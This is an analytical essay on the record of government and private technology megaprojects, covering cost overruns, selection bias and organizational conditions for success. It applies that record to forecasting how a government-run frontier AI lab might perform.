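The IT figures come from Flyvbjerg and colleagues. Public projects had the higher average, but they were also larger, with a median estimate of $1.7 million compared with $400,000 for private projects. The researchers found no significant difference between the tails of the federal and company projects, or between those of small, medium and large projects. But they tested these characteristics one at a time, so they did not measure the effect of ownership with both size and type held constant. A single private project,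 the $1,500 job, also raises the private average from about 1.2 to 1.4.

The data on bridges and tunnels cover only 15 projects, four of them private and three built by state-owned companies. The difference between private and ordinary public ownership could easily be due to chance. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that state-owned companies do worst because they escape both the public scrutiny that ministries face and the competition that private companies face. They found the same pattern in high-speed rail, but three Japanese projects strongly influenced that result, which may have had more to do with Japan than with ownership. The Channel Tunnel, which was supposed to be a model of private finance, went 80% over budget.

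The space comparison measures overruns differently for NASA and SpaceX. *How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) has overrun data for 118 NASA missions and 16 SpaceX missions. For NASA, it compares the final cost with the agency's own estimate when it committed to the mission. SpaceX does not publish its internal estimates, so the paper uses the difference between the company's bid and what the customer eventually paid. A company that charges a fixed price can lose a lot of money without affecting that figure. By that standard, Boeing's Starliner would have an overrun of only about 7%, because NASA's extra payment would count but Boeing's much larger losses would not.

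Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge that this probably favors SpaceX, but they think the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. In their view, SpaceX did better because it kept improving and reusing the same designs, while NASA built most of its missions as one-offs. They don't attribute the gap to private ownership, and they think a public agency could adopt SpaceX's approach.

Norwegian surveys suggest that the public sector's disadvantage can change over time. Before 2005, public IT projects had more problems and larger overruns than private ones, and Jørgensen reports that a lack of IT expertise among public clients was an important reason. A small survey of 80 people in 2014 found no material difference between the sectors, but it covered only the last project each person had completed, which left out canceled ones.

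Public and private projects of the same size and type can still face different circumstances. *Digitalization of Swedish Government Agencies* (2018) cites research that found that public bodies face less competition than private ones, answer to a wider range of people, and may have to follow stricter laws. A researcher asking whether a government can do the job should not adjust for these differences, because they are part of government ownership. A comparison that removed the effects of purchasing rules and political interference would not show how real governments perform.

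Overall, these studies provide little evidence that ownership alone makes a large difference, but they can't rule out a moderate one. None of them covered projects much like a frontier AI lab.

### Which failures people hear about

Selection bias is the error that arises when how cases are chosen is related to how they turned out. Suppose governments and companies each run 100 projects, and 40 fail in each sector. If reporters and auditors reveal 90% of the public failures but only 20% of the private ones, an observer will hear about 36 public failures and eight private ones. Government will seem 4.5 times as likely to fail, even though the failure rates are equal. Dividing each count by its reporting rate would give the correct figure of 40, but in practice nobody knows the reporting rates.

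Government failures almost certainly become public more often than private ones. Legislatures employ auditors to look for waste, and journalists have a legal right to request government documents. Jørgensen observes that failed public projects in Norway get much more attention than failed private ones, while the public sector does little to publicize its successes. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked 367 companies for project data, only 29 agreed. The researchers got data on federal projects through freedom of information requests, which agencies could not simply ignore. The companies that agreed were probably more confident in their results, so the private figures may make companies look more successful than they are.

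Private-sector failures tend to become public when they are too large to hide. Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe IT projects that helped bring down the American retailer Kmart and the British company Auto Windscreens. Publicly traded companies also have to disclose large losses, as Boeing did with Starliner. But a company that abandons a $50 million system may never have to disclose it.

The choice of cases can distort even surveys meant to measure failure rates. The Standish Group, a consulting firm, became well known for reports that found virtually no success among IT projects costing more than $6 million. *Double Whammy* (2013) lists the main academic objections: the sample leaned toward failures, the firm did not properly explain how it collected its data, and its categories were biased. Surveys of project managers have the opposite bias, toward success, because managers are describing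 their own work.

Another distortion comes from studying only projects that finished. Jørgensen's first surveys covered only completed projects, and in them Norwegian projects costing more than €10 million did at least as well as small ones on almost every measure. On budget control, 47% of these large projects succeeded, compared with 24% of projects under about €1 million. When Jørgensen and colleagues added uncompleted projects, the largest projects were two to three times as common among the failures. The study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues also lacks terminated projects, so its estimates of risk are probably too low.

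Secrecy hides successes as well as failures. The Corona spy satellites first returned film from orbit in 1960, but the US government did not declassify the program until 1995. Insiders exposed the NSA's failed Trailblazer program much sooner. Agencies can choose to reveal a success, as the NSA did with Accumulo, but they have good reason to keep quiet about a failure. This suggests that the secret record is worse than the public one, but there is no good way to check.

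Verdicts also change with time. GPS looked like a troubled program in 1985 and a success ten years later. The verdict depends, too, on what is treated as a single program. Britain's NHS program can be counted as one large failure or as several projects, some of which, such as digital X-rays, did well.

### Remembering only the successes

Supporters of government projects make the opposite mistake when they cite only the Manhattan Project, Apollo and GPS. People choose these examples because they worked, so supporters could cite them whether governments succeeded at 90% of ambitious programs or 5%.

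Suppose governments start 100 ambitious programs, and ten are triumphs, 50 are mediocre and 40 are failures. A politician arguing for a new national project mentions all ten triumphs and, to seem balanced, five of the failures. Two-thirds of the programs in the speech are triumphs, compared with 10% of all the programs.

Looking only at successes also makes it hard to tell what caused them. Apollo had a clear goal, for example, but so did the Soviet moon program, which failed, so a clear goal alone can't explain Apollo's success. To find out whether a feature helps, a researcher also needs to study programs that failed with it and programs that succeeded without it.

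Critics who compare government programs with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also selecting successes. These companies outcompeted others such as Inflection AI, which raised more than $1 billion to build advanced models before Microsoft hired away its founders and most of its staff in 2024. The average government program may well look bad next to the best private labs, but the average private lab does too.

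### A fair sample and a fair counterfactual

A fair sample would include every project that each sector approved in a given period, listed before anyone knew the results. Researchers would follow all of them to the same point, including those that managers canceled, merged or renamed. They would compare projects of similar size, type and novelty, measure cost against the first approved baseline, and use one definition of failure for both sectors. No existing study does all of this, mainly because companies do not have to open their records.

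The sample would also have to be large. Suppose the true failure rates are 40% for public projects and 30% for private ones. Researchers would need about 360 projects from each sector to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test. There have been far fewer programs than that on the scale of Apollo.

Judging a government program fairly requires comparing it with what would have happened without it, and a cost overrun doesn't measure that. Suppose a government budgets $2 billion for a system and spends $3 billion. A company would have charged $2.8 billion, with a 30% chance of spending all the money and delivering nothing. Buying from companies would then have cost an average of $4 billion for each working system, so the government program was the better deal despite its 50% overrun. But if a suitable commercial product was going to appear a year later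 anyway, the program might have been a waste even if it had met its budget.

Some programs, such as the Manhattan Project, had no private alternative. For others, the best evidence comes from comparing programs within one agency, such as NASA's Space Launch System and Commercial Crew, though even those two differed in difficulty.

Since there are so few close matches, forecasters have to choose a reference class, the set of past cases they consider similar enough to a new project. A narrow class contains too few cases to be reliable, while a broad one includes cases that may not be relevant. The choice can matter a great deal even for familiar technology. *Different Cost Performance* (2013), a study of Dutch transport projects, notes that rail has the largest average cost overrun of any project type worldwide but the smallest in the Netherlands. A Dutch official who relied on the global figures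 would have expected rail to have the largest overruns.

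## Organizational conditions that separate success from failure

Forecasters could choose a reference class more easily if they knew which features of a program matter. Auditors, historians and engineers who have studied government programs tend to recommend the same eight: in-house technical capacity, one leader with authority, a clear goal, mature technology at the start, competing approaches, iterative development, stable funding, and the ability to stop. Each makes sense in theory and has some evidence to support it, but also has exceptions.

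### Expertise and authority

Without in-house technical capacity, officials have to take a contractor's word that a design is sound or a schedule realistic. NASA's engineers could challenge Apollo's contractors on technical grounds, whereas the FBI needed outside engineers to find the basic flaws in the Virtual Case File. But expertise is little help if managers overrule it or if all the experts share the same mistake. NSA managers chose Trailblazer even though the agency employed the people who built ThinThread, and ICOT's researchers shared a mistake even though they knew as much about logic programming as anyone.

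A leader with authority can settle disputes between offices that would otherwise drag on. George Mueller could order all-up testing of the Saturn V over the objections of von Braun's engineers. William Black kept Trailblazer's key decisions for himself but was too busy to follow the program closely. Trilogy, the FBI program that included the Virtual Case File, went through 15 key managers. Operation Warp Speed, however, did well with two leaders, the vaccine scientist Moncef Slaoui and General Gustave Perna, who handled logistics.

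### Goals and technology

When a program has a clear goal, thousands of people can use the same test to decide what to leave out. Apollo had one, whereas the less successful federal energy programs of the 1970s had several conflicting goals. But OCX failed even though it had a clear goal, which was to control the new GPS satellites.

Programs need mature technology because nobody can predict how long an invention will take. The Pentagon has a fast track for programs that should take no more than five years, and GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology. Nine of those 18 had several immature technologies and made limited progress on them. The Manhattan Project is an exception, since it succeeded even though DuPont built Hanford while scientists were still working out the physics. Mature technology also doesn't guarantee that a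 program will finish on time, since the Space Launch System reused the shuttle's engines and still flew years late.

### Rival approaches and small steps

Backing several approaches protects a program if one of them fails, as NASA's second supplier did when Starliner failed. It also costs more, and Apollo succeeded with one rocket, one spacecraft and one route to the moon. Having several suppliers is not enough if they never compete. The NHS program hired four suppliers for its care records but gave each its own regions.

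Iterative development lets users find mistakes while they are still easy to fix. The old GPS ground system improved this way while OCX was failing. The method suits software better than products that are useless until complete. Warp Speed, for example, could not have released a partial vaccine and improved it later. Iterative development also doesn't make up for bad management. The NSA split its work into smaller programs under Turbulence and still had delays and overruns.

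### Money and the power to stop

Stable funding lets managers keep a team together and sign long contracts. NASA's Commercial Crew Program got less than it asked for in its early years, and both capsules were late. But GPS succeeded despite losing 30% of its planned budget, and Trailblazer failed even though its budget seemed safe.

A government that can cancel a project can spend the money on something better. NASA, for example, was able to drop the rocket company Kistler and spend the remaining money on a replacement. But governments can also cancel too soon. In the early 1980s the Air Force tried to stop funding GPS, which would have been a serious mistake.

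These two conditions also conflict, because a program that officials can easily stop does not have secure funding. One way to reconcile them is to give an agency a steady budget and let it move money freely between projects.

### The programs in one table

The table rates 14 programs on each condition. Y means the condition was largely present, P partly present, and N largely absent. "Could stop" means officials could have dropped a failing design, a supplier or the whole program without a crippling loss.

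| Program | In-house experts | Strong leader | Clear goal | Mature technology | Rival approaches | Small steps | Stable money | Could stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | P | Y | Y | N | Y | N | Y | Y | Success |
| Apollo | Y | Y | Y | P | N | P | Y | N | Success |
| GPS | Y | Y | Y | P | Y | Y | N | Y | Success |
| Commercial Crew | P | P | Y | P | Y | P | N | Y | Success |
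| Warp Speed | Y | P | Y | P | Y | N | Y | Y | Success |
| SAGE | N | N | Y | P | P | P | Y | N | Mixed |
| Fifth Generation | Y | Y | P | N | N | P | Y | N | Mixed |
| F-35 | P | N | P | N | P | P | Y | N | Mixed |
| Space Launch System | Y | N | P | Y | N | N | Y | N | Mixed |
| Trailblazer | P | P | N | N | N | N | Y | Y | Failure |
| Virtual Case File | N | N | N | Y | N | N | Y | Y | Failure |
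| NHS care records | N | P | P | P | N | N | Y | P | Failure |
| Future Combat Systems | N | N | P | N | N | P | Y | Y | Failure |
| OCX | P | N | Y | N | N | P | Y | P | Failure |

A clear goal and rival approaches seem to distinguish the successes from the failures best. All five successes had a clear goal, compared with one of the five failures. Four of the successes had rival approaches, and none of the failures did. Stable funding does not appear to help, since every failure had it, but the table may understate its importance because programs that run out of money early rarely become famous enough to be included.

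There are good reasons not to trust these patterns. People partly inferred the conditions from these same programs, so the programs can't independently test them. There are also very few cases. A column with six Ys among the ten clear successes and failures would have a Y for all five successes by luck one time in 42. With eight such columns, the chance of this happening at least once is about one in six.

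Hindsight probably distorts the ratings even more. Future Combat Systems began with the goal of a 19-ton vehicle that would fit in a C-130. That goal is about as easy to check as a moon landing, and it would probably have earned a Y if the vehicles had worked. The "could stop" column has the opposite problem, because the best evidence that officials could stop a program is that they stopped it.

### Evidence from 122,533 contracts

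Studies of ordinary purchases avoid some of these problems because they include thousands of cases that nobody picked for being famous. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2019) covers 122,533 completed US federal contracts for services and construction from 2010 to 2015, managed by 96 bureaus in 23 agencies. It measures each bureau's competence with a government survey that asks employees to rate the overall quality of their own unit's work.

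In a simple comparison, NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the two agencies rated most competent, had worse contract delays and overruns than the two rated least competent, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Justice Department. This is probably because competent agencies get the hardest contracts.

The researchers needed something that changed a bureau's competence but not the difficulty of its contracts, so they used deaths among its staff. They focused on relatively young, well-paid managers and other office workers, whose loss should disrupt a badly run office most. They estimated how these deaths changed the competence ratings, and then how those changes were related to contract results. A one standard deviation increase in competence reduced days of delay by 23%, cost overruns by 29%, and the number of renegotiations by about half. If every bureau had been as competent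 as NASA's Glenn Research Center, which was at about the 90th percentile, overruns would have fallen by about $2.6 billion a year.

This method assumes that a death affects contracts only by making the bureau less competent in general, which may not hold if the person who died was managing one of the contracts. Some of the estimates also changed between versions. In a VoxEU summary of the 2018 version, the researchers calculated that matching Glenn would save 7.2 million days across all the contracts, compared with 4.8 million in the 2019 version. Half the contracts were for less than about $87,000, which makes them far smaller purchases than a fighter jet.

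In the study, cooperation among employees seemed to explain more of a bureau's competence than their skills or incentives did, although the researchers could not estimate the three effects separately. If the researchers are right, a government that hires brilliant engineers will get much less out of them in an office where people don't work well together.

Giving officials more authority may also help. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) used engineers' assessments of about 4,700 public projects in Nigeria. Completion rates were about 18% higher where officials had one standard deviation more autonomy, and about 14% lower where they faced more monitoring and incentives. These are correlations, and Decarolis and colleagues did not find a clear negative effect of incentives in the United States.

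### The ARPA model

DARPA, the Pentagon agency behind Strategic Computing, combines several of the eight conditions. It has no laboratories. It employs about 100 program managers, usually for three to five years, and recruits many of them from universities and companies. Each manager designs a program around a technical problem, pays several teams to work on it, and can move money away from struggling teams. The US government has copied this model for energy, intelligence and health, and Britain has created a similar agency, ARIA.

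The energy version, ARPA-E, has produced the best data. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and other clean energy startups. The funded companies patented at about twice the rate of similar startups. They also did better as businesses than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than other clean energy startups. The sample is small, and ARPA-E may have chosen companies that would have patented a lot anyway.

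In a working paper, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney used ARPA-E's internal records to study how its managers choose which proposals to fund. The managers tended to favor proposals on which outside reviewers disagreed, and Goldstein and Kearney found no sign that these projects did worse in the short run. This modestly supports letting one person decide instead of averaging a committee's scores.

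*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) argues that the DARPA model suits young technologies that could improve quickly and that private investors are slow to fund. The model is also easy to copy badly. Congress created a Homeland Security version in 2002, but that agency never had DARPA's independence or control of its budget, and it achieved much less. Even the model's successes are evidence about funding many small teams, and DARPA usually hands a successful technology to someone else before the expensive engineering begins.

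### Why programs "fail slow"

Officials keep starting programs without these well-known conditions, and in June 2026 GAO blamed much of the problem on the Pentagon's budget process. Officials have to secure money years ahead, before they know whether a design will work, and money they don't commit quickly may go to another program. So they award a huge development contract early and treat spending as a sign of progress. The program passes its first reviews on paperwork and optimistic assumptions. When the problems become obvious, managers buy fewer units, drop features or accept equipment that doesn't work properly, a pattern GAO calls "failing slow."

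Since 2018 the Army has tried three versions of an augmented reality headset for soldiers, in a program estimated at $1.8 billion. The Army produced nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two versions, but they fell short of what soldiers needed and are being put into storage. The Navy committed more than $3.4 billion to six frigates before completing their basic and functional design, then stopped work on four of them. Delays also cause further delays, because the military spends money keeping old equipment running and has less left to fix the new equipment that is late.

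GAO contrasts this with leading companies, which review the case for each product at least every six months. They ask whether customers still want it, what it should include, what it is worth to the company and when it will be ready. They wait to make their largest investments until they have a proven design for a minimum viable product, and they leave features that aren't ready for a later version.

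Suppose a program costs $1 billion a year for ten years and its design turns out not to work. Without reviews, the government loses $10 billion. If a review after two years has an 80% chance of catching the problem, and nobody catches it later, the expected loss falls to $3.6 billion. But if the same review wrongly stops one sound program in five, it could cancel one that would have been as valuable as GPS.

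GAO chose the 14 companies behind its advice partly for their rankings, awards and financial success, so we cannot tell how many unsuccessful companies also reviewed their products every six months. The same selection bias affects lists of famous government projects. The evidence on budget incentives is stronger because it comes from decades of audits of programs that went badly as well as ones that went well.

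### The Pentagon's 2025 reforms

On November 7, 2025, the Secretary of Defense issued two memoranda that addressed many of these complaints. One ordered a new acquisition system built around speed. The other abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the Pentagon's process for writing weapon requirements. A strategy published the same month proposed managing related weapons as a portfolio instead of one program at a time, and matching tests to the size and type of each program.

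Congress put some of this into law in its defense act for 2026. The act established portfolio acquisition executives, who have authority over the plans and budgets of a group of programs. They must use iterative development, and they can change or end a project that is going badly. The Army has since also given these executives the authority to release new equipment to soldiers, according to *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* (Edwards, 2026).

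It is too early to know whether weapons will arrive sooner. GAO said in June 2026 that it could not yet see any tangible results. A month later, only one of 19 major programs and four of 23 fast-track programs had fully adopted a minimum viable product (Bennet 2026, *GAO Report*). Most of those programs began before the reforms, so these figures are more useful as a baseline than as evidence of whether the reforms worked.

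The newest evidence is a GAO report from December 3, 2026, on the military services' proposed policies. GAO found that the policies included some good practices, such as giving users and other interested groups a say in decisions. But they did not fully adopt iterative development or let portfolio managers make trade-offs, partly because the services hesitated to give those managers that much power. The services also found it hard to combine requirements, budgets and purchasing, which separate offices had always handled.

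The Pentagon has also been losing the people it needs to carry out the reforms. Of 48 programs GAO surveyed in its July 2026 assessment, 40 reported workforce problems and 37 had lost staff. One office lost 38% of its core personnel in a year and replaced only a third of them. Another said new hires from outside government needed eight months to a year to become useful. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that after workforce cuts, weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they worked and could survive an attack. Faster acquisition requires better technical judgment because officials have less time to correct mistakes.

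Earlier reforms are also a reason for caution. *Durable Defense* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that wants Congress to make the changes last, argues that the Pentagon has repeatedly resisted sustained reform because its incentives favor continuity over experiments. GAO has recommended more iterative policies since 2022, and by June 2026 the Pentagon had carried out almost none of those recommendations.

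### Fixed goals and changing requirements

Apollo suggests that a program can combine a clear goal with iterative development if its purpose stays fixed and its requirements can change. Kennedy's one-sentence goal never changed, while the programmers kept rewriting the guidance software. Parkinson's GPS office also had two simple aims and let the engineers work out how to meet them. By contrast, OCX's managers adopted iterative methods but kept a fixed list of requirements, so they had little freedom to use what they learned.

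It is hard to tell whether a program that keeps changing its plans is learning or drifting. The FBI kept changing the Virtual Case File and the NSA kept redesigning Trailblazer, and the changes helped neither program. Most of the FBI's changes came before agents had used a working version, so they reflected new opinions about what agents needed rather than evidence from use. A sensible rule would be to make changes hard to approve until users have tried a working version, and to allow them freely after that. Apollo's configuration control was stricter than this rule.

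Changing requirements also make it harder to hold anyone accountable. Auditors can compare a conventional program with its baseline, but a manager whose requirements keep changing can describe almost any result as progress. GAO's answer is to judge repeatedly whether the results so far justify more money. That works only if the person judging understands the technology and is willing to deny funding.

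Even a fixed goal can become outdated. Hardly anything except a Soviet landing could have made Apollo's goal obsolete between 1961 and 1969, but missiles replaced bombers as the main threat while SAGE's designers were still building the system. When conditions change quickly, reviewers need to check regularly whether the goal is still worth reaching, as well as whether the program is on course to reach it.

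### What a government can create on purpose

A government can choose to fund several approaches, build in small steps and hold back most of the money until something works. None of this requires an emergency, and NASA did much of it for cargo flights in 2006. Technical capacity takes longer to develop. Britain took about two years to build up its AI Security Institute. But such teams are fragile, as the sudden closure of the American digital team 18F showed.

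Whether a program can start with mature technology depends mostly on earlier research. A government can fund that research but can't know which parts it will later need. The federal grants that helped make mRNA vaccines possible came years before Covid-19 appeared. How clear a goal can be depends partly on the problem. A president can order a moon landing, but making energy cheap and clean involves trade-offs that remain however firmly a president states the goal.

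Stable money and unified authority are the hardest conditions to arrange in ordinary times. Congress votes on budgets every year, and departments rarely give up power to each other voluntarily. War removed these obstacles for the Manhattan Project, and the pandemic removed many of them for Warp Speed. The collapse of HealthCare.gov did the same on a small scale. The engineers who repaired the site had the president's backing only because it had failed so publicly.

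Emergencies also make people tolerate waste. In 1942 nobody was going to punish Groves for building a uranium plant that turned out to be unnecessary, and the government lost little politically by paying for vaccines that the FDA never authorized. Outside an emergency, an auditor might list both as failures. A government that wants to fund competing approaches in normal times has to accept that some will fail, and tell its auditors and legislators so before it spends the money.

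## What the record predicts for a government frontier AI lab

Opponents of a government AI lab tend to cite HealthCare.gov, and supporters tend to cite the Manhattan Project or Apollo. To forecast from these examples, each side must assume a lot about how closely frontier AI resembles the older programs.

### The pessimistic argument

*The government has no business in AI*, an opinion article from the free-market think tank CEI, argues that government can't keep pace with leading technology companies. It cites HealthCare.gov and the billions of dollars the IRS recently needed to update its computers. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarizes a similar view from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that nationalization would give America's competitors the lead because governments have historically failed to scale up advanced software.

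Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Governments do badly at fast-moving software.
2. Frontier AI is fast-moving software.
3. A government lab would inherit whatever makes governments bad at it.
4. So the lab would be slow or badly run.

The record supports the claim that governments do badly when they order a large system in one piece from a contractor they can't supervise. Several famous government software programs went badly, but it is much less certain that governments do badly at software in general. Studies of thousands of projects have found little sign that public or private ownership alone makes a large difference. Sentinel, the rebuilt NHS Spine and the old GPS ground system all did useful work, and HealthCare.gov was working two months after it failed. The NSA also wrote a security component for Linux that is now part of Android phones, which counts against the argument in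 the Examiner's version of the article that government should no more develop AI than build an operating system.

Frontier AI moves fast, but in some ways it is easier to manage than the Virtual Case File was. Researchers usually try ideas on small models before paying for a large training run, which is a form of iterative development. They can also test a new model against the old one within days, whereas fully testing the Virtual Case File would have meant waiting for 28,000 FBI employees to change how they worked.

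A government lab could avoid some of the usual problems. Congress can waive purchasing rules, as it did for the Atomic Energy Commission, and a lab the state takes over whole would bring its own experts. Political interference is harder to remove. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A government with similar power over an AI company might also choose the company's data center sites for political reasons.

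Thierer argues more broadly that markets discover which ideas work, and that officials who pick winners in advance will miss some. That is a good argument against replacing every company with a single project, but a much weaker one against adding a public lab to the private ones.

Anyone who gives each of the first three claims an 80% chance, independently of the others, should give a 51% chance to all three being true. People usually make this argument with much more confidence than that, although the lab could still turn out badly for some other reason.

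### The optimistic argument

Supporters of a government frontier AI lab assume that the Manhattan Project and Apollo show what the American government can do when it tries, that building AGI is a similar task, and that a president could recreate the conditions that made those programs work.

The first assumption suffers from selection bias, and the comparison with AI is weak because neither program had commercial rivals. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, suspects that such analogies appeal partly because they are comforting. Anyone who compares AI to the nuclear arms race already knows that the world survived the arms race.

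Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear analogy useful as a warning against giving enormous power to one person, whether a president or a chief executive. But unlike a bomb, which does its damage directly, AI can do harm long after its release, when people misuse it on a large scale. Gibbons wants to give the US government time to deal with these threats. The difference also matters for judging competence, because a government AI lab that released its models would have to run a reliable service for millions of users. That is more like running HealthCare.gov than Los Alamos, which never had to serve the public.

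Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer Apollo as a model because it was civilian and open. Their program would spread AI through the economy, improve health care and education, research safety, collect national data, expand nuclear power and manage diplomacy with China. It would also fund alternatives to today's AI methods, which is sensible. But Apollo had one goal, and a program with this many goals looks more like the federal energy research of the 1970s.

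Even the Manhattan Project began slowly. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in "The Project", an essay in *Situational Awareness*, that after Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. For months in 1941, an American committee ignored a British finding that a bomb would work. The full effort started only that December. A government AI lab that lost two years this way would start several model generations behind.

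### Positions that don't depend on competence

Aschenbrenner nevertheless expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and thinks it is necessary, though he isn't confident it would be competent. He argues that companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies, that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that commercial rivals will struggle to slow down for safety. He doesn't think the project requires literal nationalization, and suggests that the labs might work with the Pentagon the way Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Those relationships produced Future Combat Systems and the F-35, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

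Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to seize the AI companies because they are dangerous and are embedding themselves in the security services. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would turn the companies into national laboratories only after they fail financially. They claim that such laboratories have a long record of success, but they want the labs to make AI useful instead of pursuing AGI. They would also limit training runs according to their cost and public benefit, so a lab that fell behind the frontier could still succeed on their terms.

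Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ranks private, national and US-led allied projects on seven properties. The national project ranks first for security and the private one for feasibility. The allied project, which would include companies, ranks first for the other five, including safety and legitimacy, but last for feasibility, the property closest to competence. Belfield's main analogy for the allied project is the F-35, whose overruns he acknowledges.

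Some opponents would object even to a very competent government lab. Cowen writes in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026) that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself." Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought lean against centralization for a similar reason, but they think whether there is one project or several matters less than how well that arrangement is done.

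In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) wants the state to act as a referee instead of the main player. Hadshar and Davidson point out that good outcomes depend heavily on the government either way, since it must manage a single project well or regulate several well. So people who think the state is too incompetent to run a lab should also worry about its ability to regulate one. But regulation needs fewer people, and Britain took about two years to build a team that could test frontier models.

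### Pace and scale

Google released four models in seven weeks in the fall of 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Some releases are minor, so progress is slower than the count suggests. But the policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. A government lab that took three months to approve a release could lose most of that period. The Pentagon starts planning a budget about two years before it can spend the money.

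The companies also spend far more than past government programs did. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports plans by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totaling up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. Chessen and Martell estimate that a program on Apollo's scale would cost about $100 billion a year today, and Schneier and Sanders put the whole federal research budget at $200 billion.

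A government lab wouldn't have to match the $740 billion, since much of that money pays for computers that serve customers. But Belfield estimated that by 2030 the data center for a single leading training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Congress can approve such sums in a crisis. Situational Awareness notes that Congress approved spending equal to more than 10% of the country's annual output within weeks in 2020. In 2026, however, both chambers turned down $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's new AI and quantum office.

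### Could AI replace the missing engineers?

The AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's new code in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). If AI does most of the engineering, a government might not need the engineers it can't hire.

This depends on whether AI adds to the work of human engineers or multiplies it. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers and a government lab has 200. If AI does the work of 5,000 engineers at each, the company has the equivalent of 6,000 and the government lab 5,200, so the company's lead shrinks to about 15%. If AI instead makes every engineer ten times as productive, the company still gets five times as much done.

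For now, AI seems mostly to increase how much human developers can do. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. But this may be changing quickly. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

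A government lab would also need access to the best models, which companies use internally before they sell them. If the state took over a company, it would also get that company's newest models, but a new agency would have to rent older ones from its competitors. Either way, the lab would need people who could choose the right experiments and notice the AI's mistakes, and governments have long been short of people with that judgment.

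### The best of four labs

A simple model shows what a country might lose by relying on one new lab. Suppose a lab's quality depends on many small decisions about whom to hire and what to try, and varies at random along a bell curve. If four companies each start an independent lab, the best of them will on average be 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. A single, equally competent government lab will on average be at the mean, and has a one in five chance of beating all four, because each of the five labs is equally likely to be the best.

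If one standard deviation is worth six months of progress, the new lab would on average be about six months behind the leader, plus the time it took to start. Pooling every company's chips might make up for this, but only if the extra computing power were worth more than six months of progress.

Real labs are not independent. They hire each other's staff, read the same papers and buy similar chips. If the correlation between any two labs is ρ, the best of four has an expected advantage, in standard deviations, of

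1.03 × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 the advantage falls to 0.73, and with 0.9 it falls to 0.33. Schneier and Sanders think the best models already perform similarly. If they are right, the correlation is high and a country would lose little by having one lab. But labs this similar may also share a mistake, and with only one lab left, fewer outsiders would be able to find it.

Taking over the leading lab changes the result more. The government's lab would start 1.03 standard deviations above the mean and fall only if the takeover drove away staff or slowed decisions. If that lowered it by half a standard deviation, the lab would be worse than it was as a company but still better than the average new lab.

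The government would also have to choose a lab that will stay good. Suppose the correlation between a lab's quality now and its quality in two years is 0.6. Today's best lab would then be expected to be 0.62 standard deviations better than the average lab in two years, before counting any damage from the takeover. If the other companies stayed open, one of them would probably have overtaken it.

### Predictions for each form of government lab

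The table applies the conditions for success to the four forms a government lab could take. The predictions are judgments based on a small, biased set of cases, so they are less certain than the table makes them look.

| Form | Conditions it would start with | Conditions it might lack | Prediction for capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalized company | Experts, working technology, small steps | Leaders free of politics, rival approaches | Stays near the frontier if it keeps its managers and pay, otherwise falls behind within about two years |
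| New agency | One leader, perhaps a clear goal | Experts, working technology | Unlikely to reach the frontier within three years unless it hires a whole leading team |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | Flexible hiring, experience with supercomputers | Rival approaches, the power to drop its contractor | Near the frontier if a leading AI company runs it, otherwise a year or more behind |
| Public-private partnership | Experts, rival approaches, small steps | Government experts, the power to stop | Most likely to stay at the frontier |

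For a nationalized company, pay may matter most. Schneier and Sanders would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let anyone who objects go elsewhere. If private labs were still hiring, many of the best people would probably leave to join them. The state might keep more of them by nationalizing every American lab at once, but some would then move abroad or leave the field.

A new agency would need many more people than Britain's AI Security Institute, so hiring them could take longer than two years. Elon Musk's company xAI moved faster, producing a model that topped a popular public ranking less than two years after its founding in 2023. But Musk could offer shares in the company and approve a data center without asking a legislature.

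The US government has more experience with contractor-operated laboratories than with any other form. Their record depends heavily on who the contractor is. The University of California could recruit physicists for Los Alamos because physicists already worked at universities. The equivalent today would be an AI company operating the laboratory, and that company might become as hard for the government to replace as Lockheed Martin is on the F-35.

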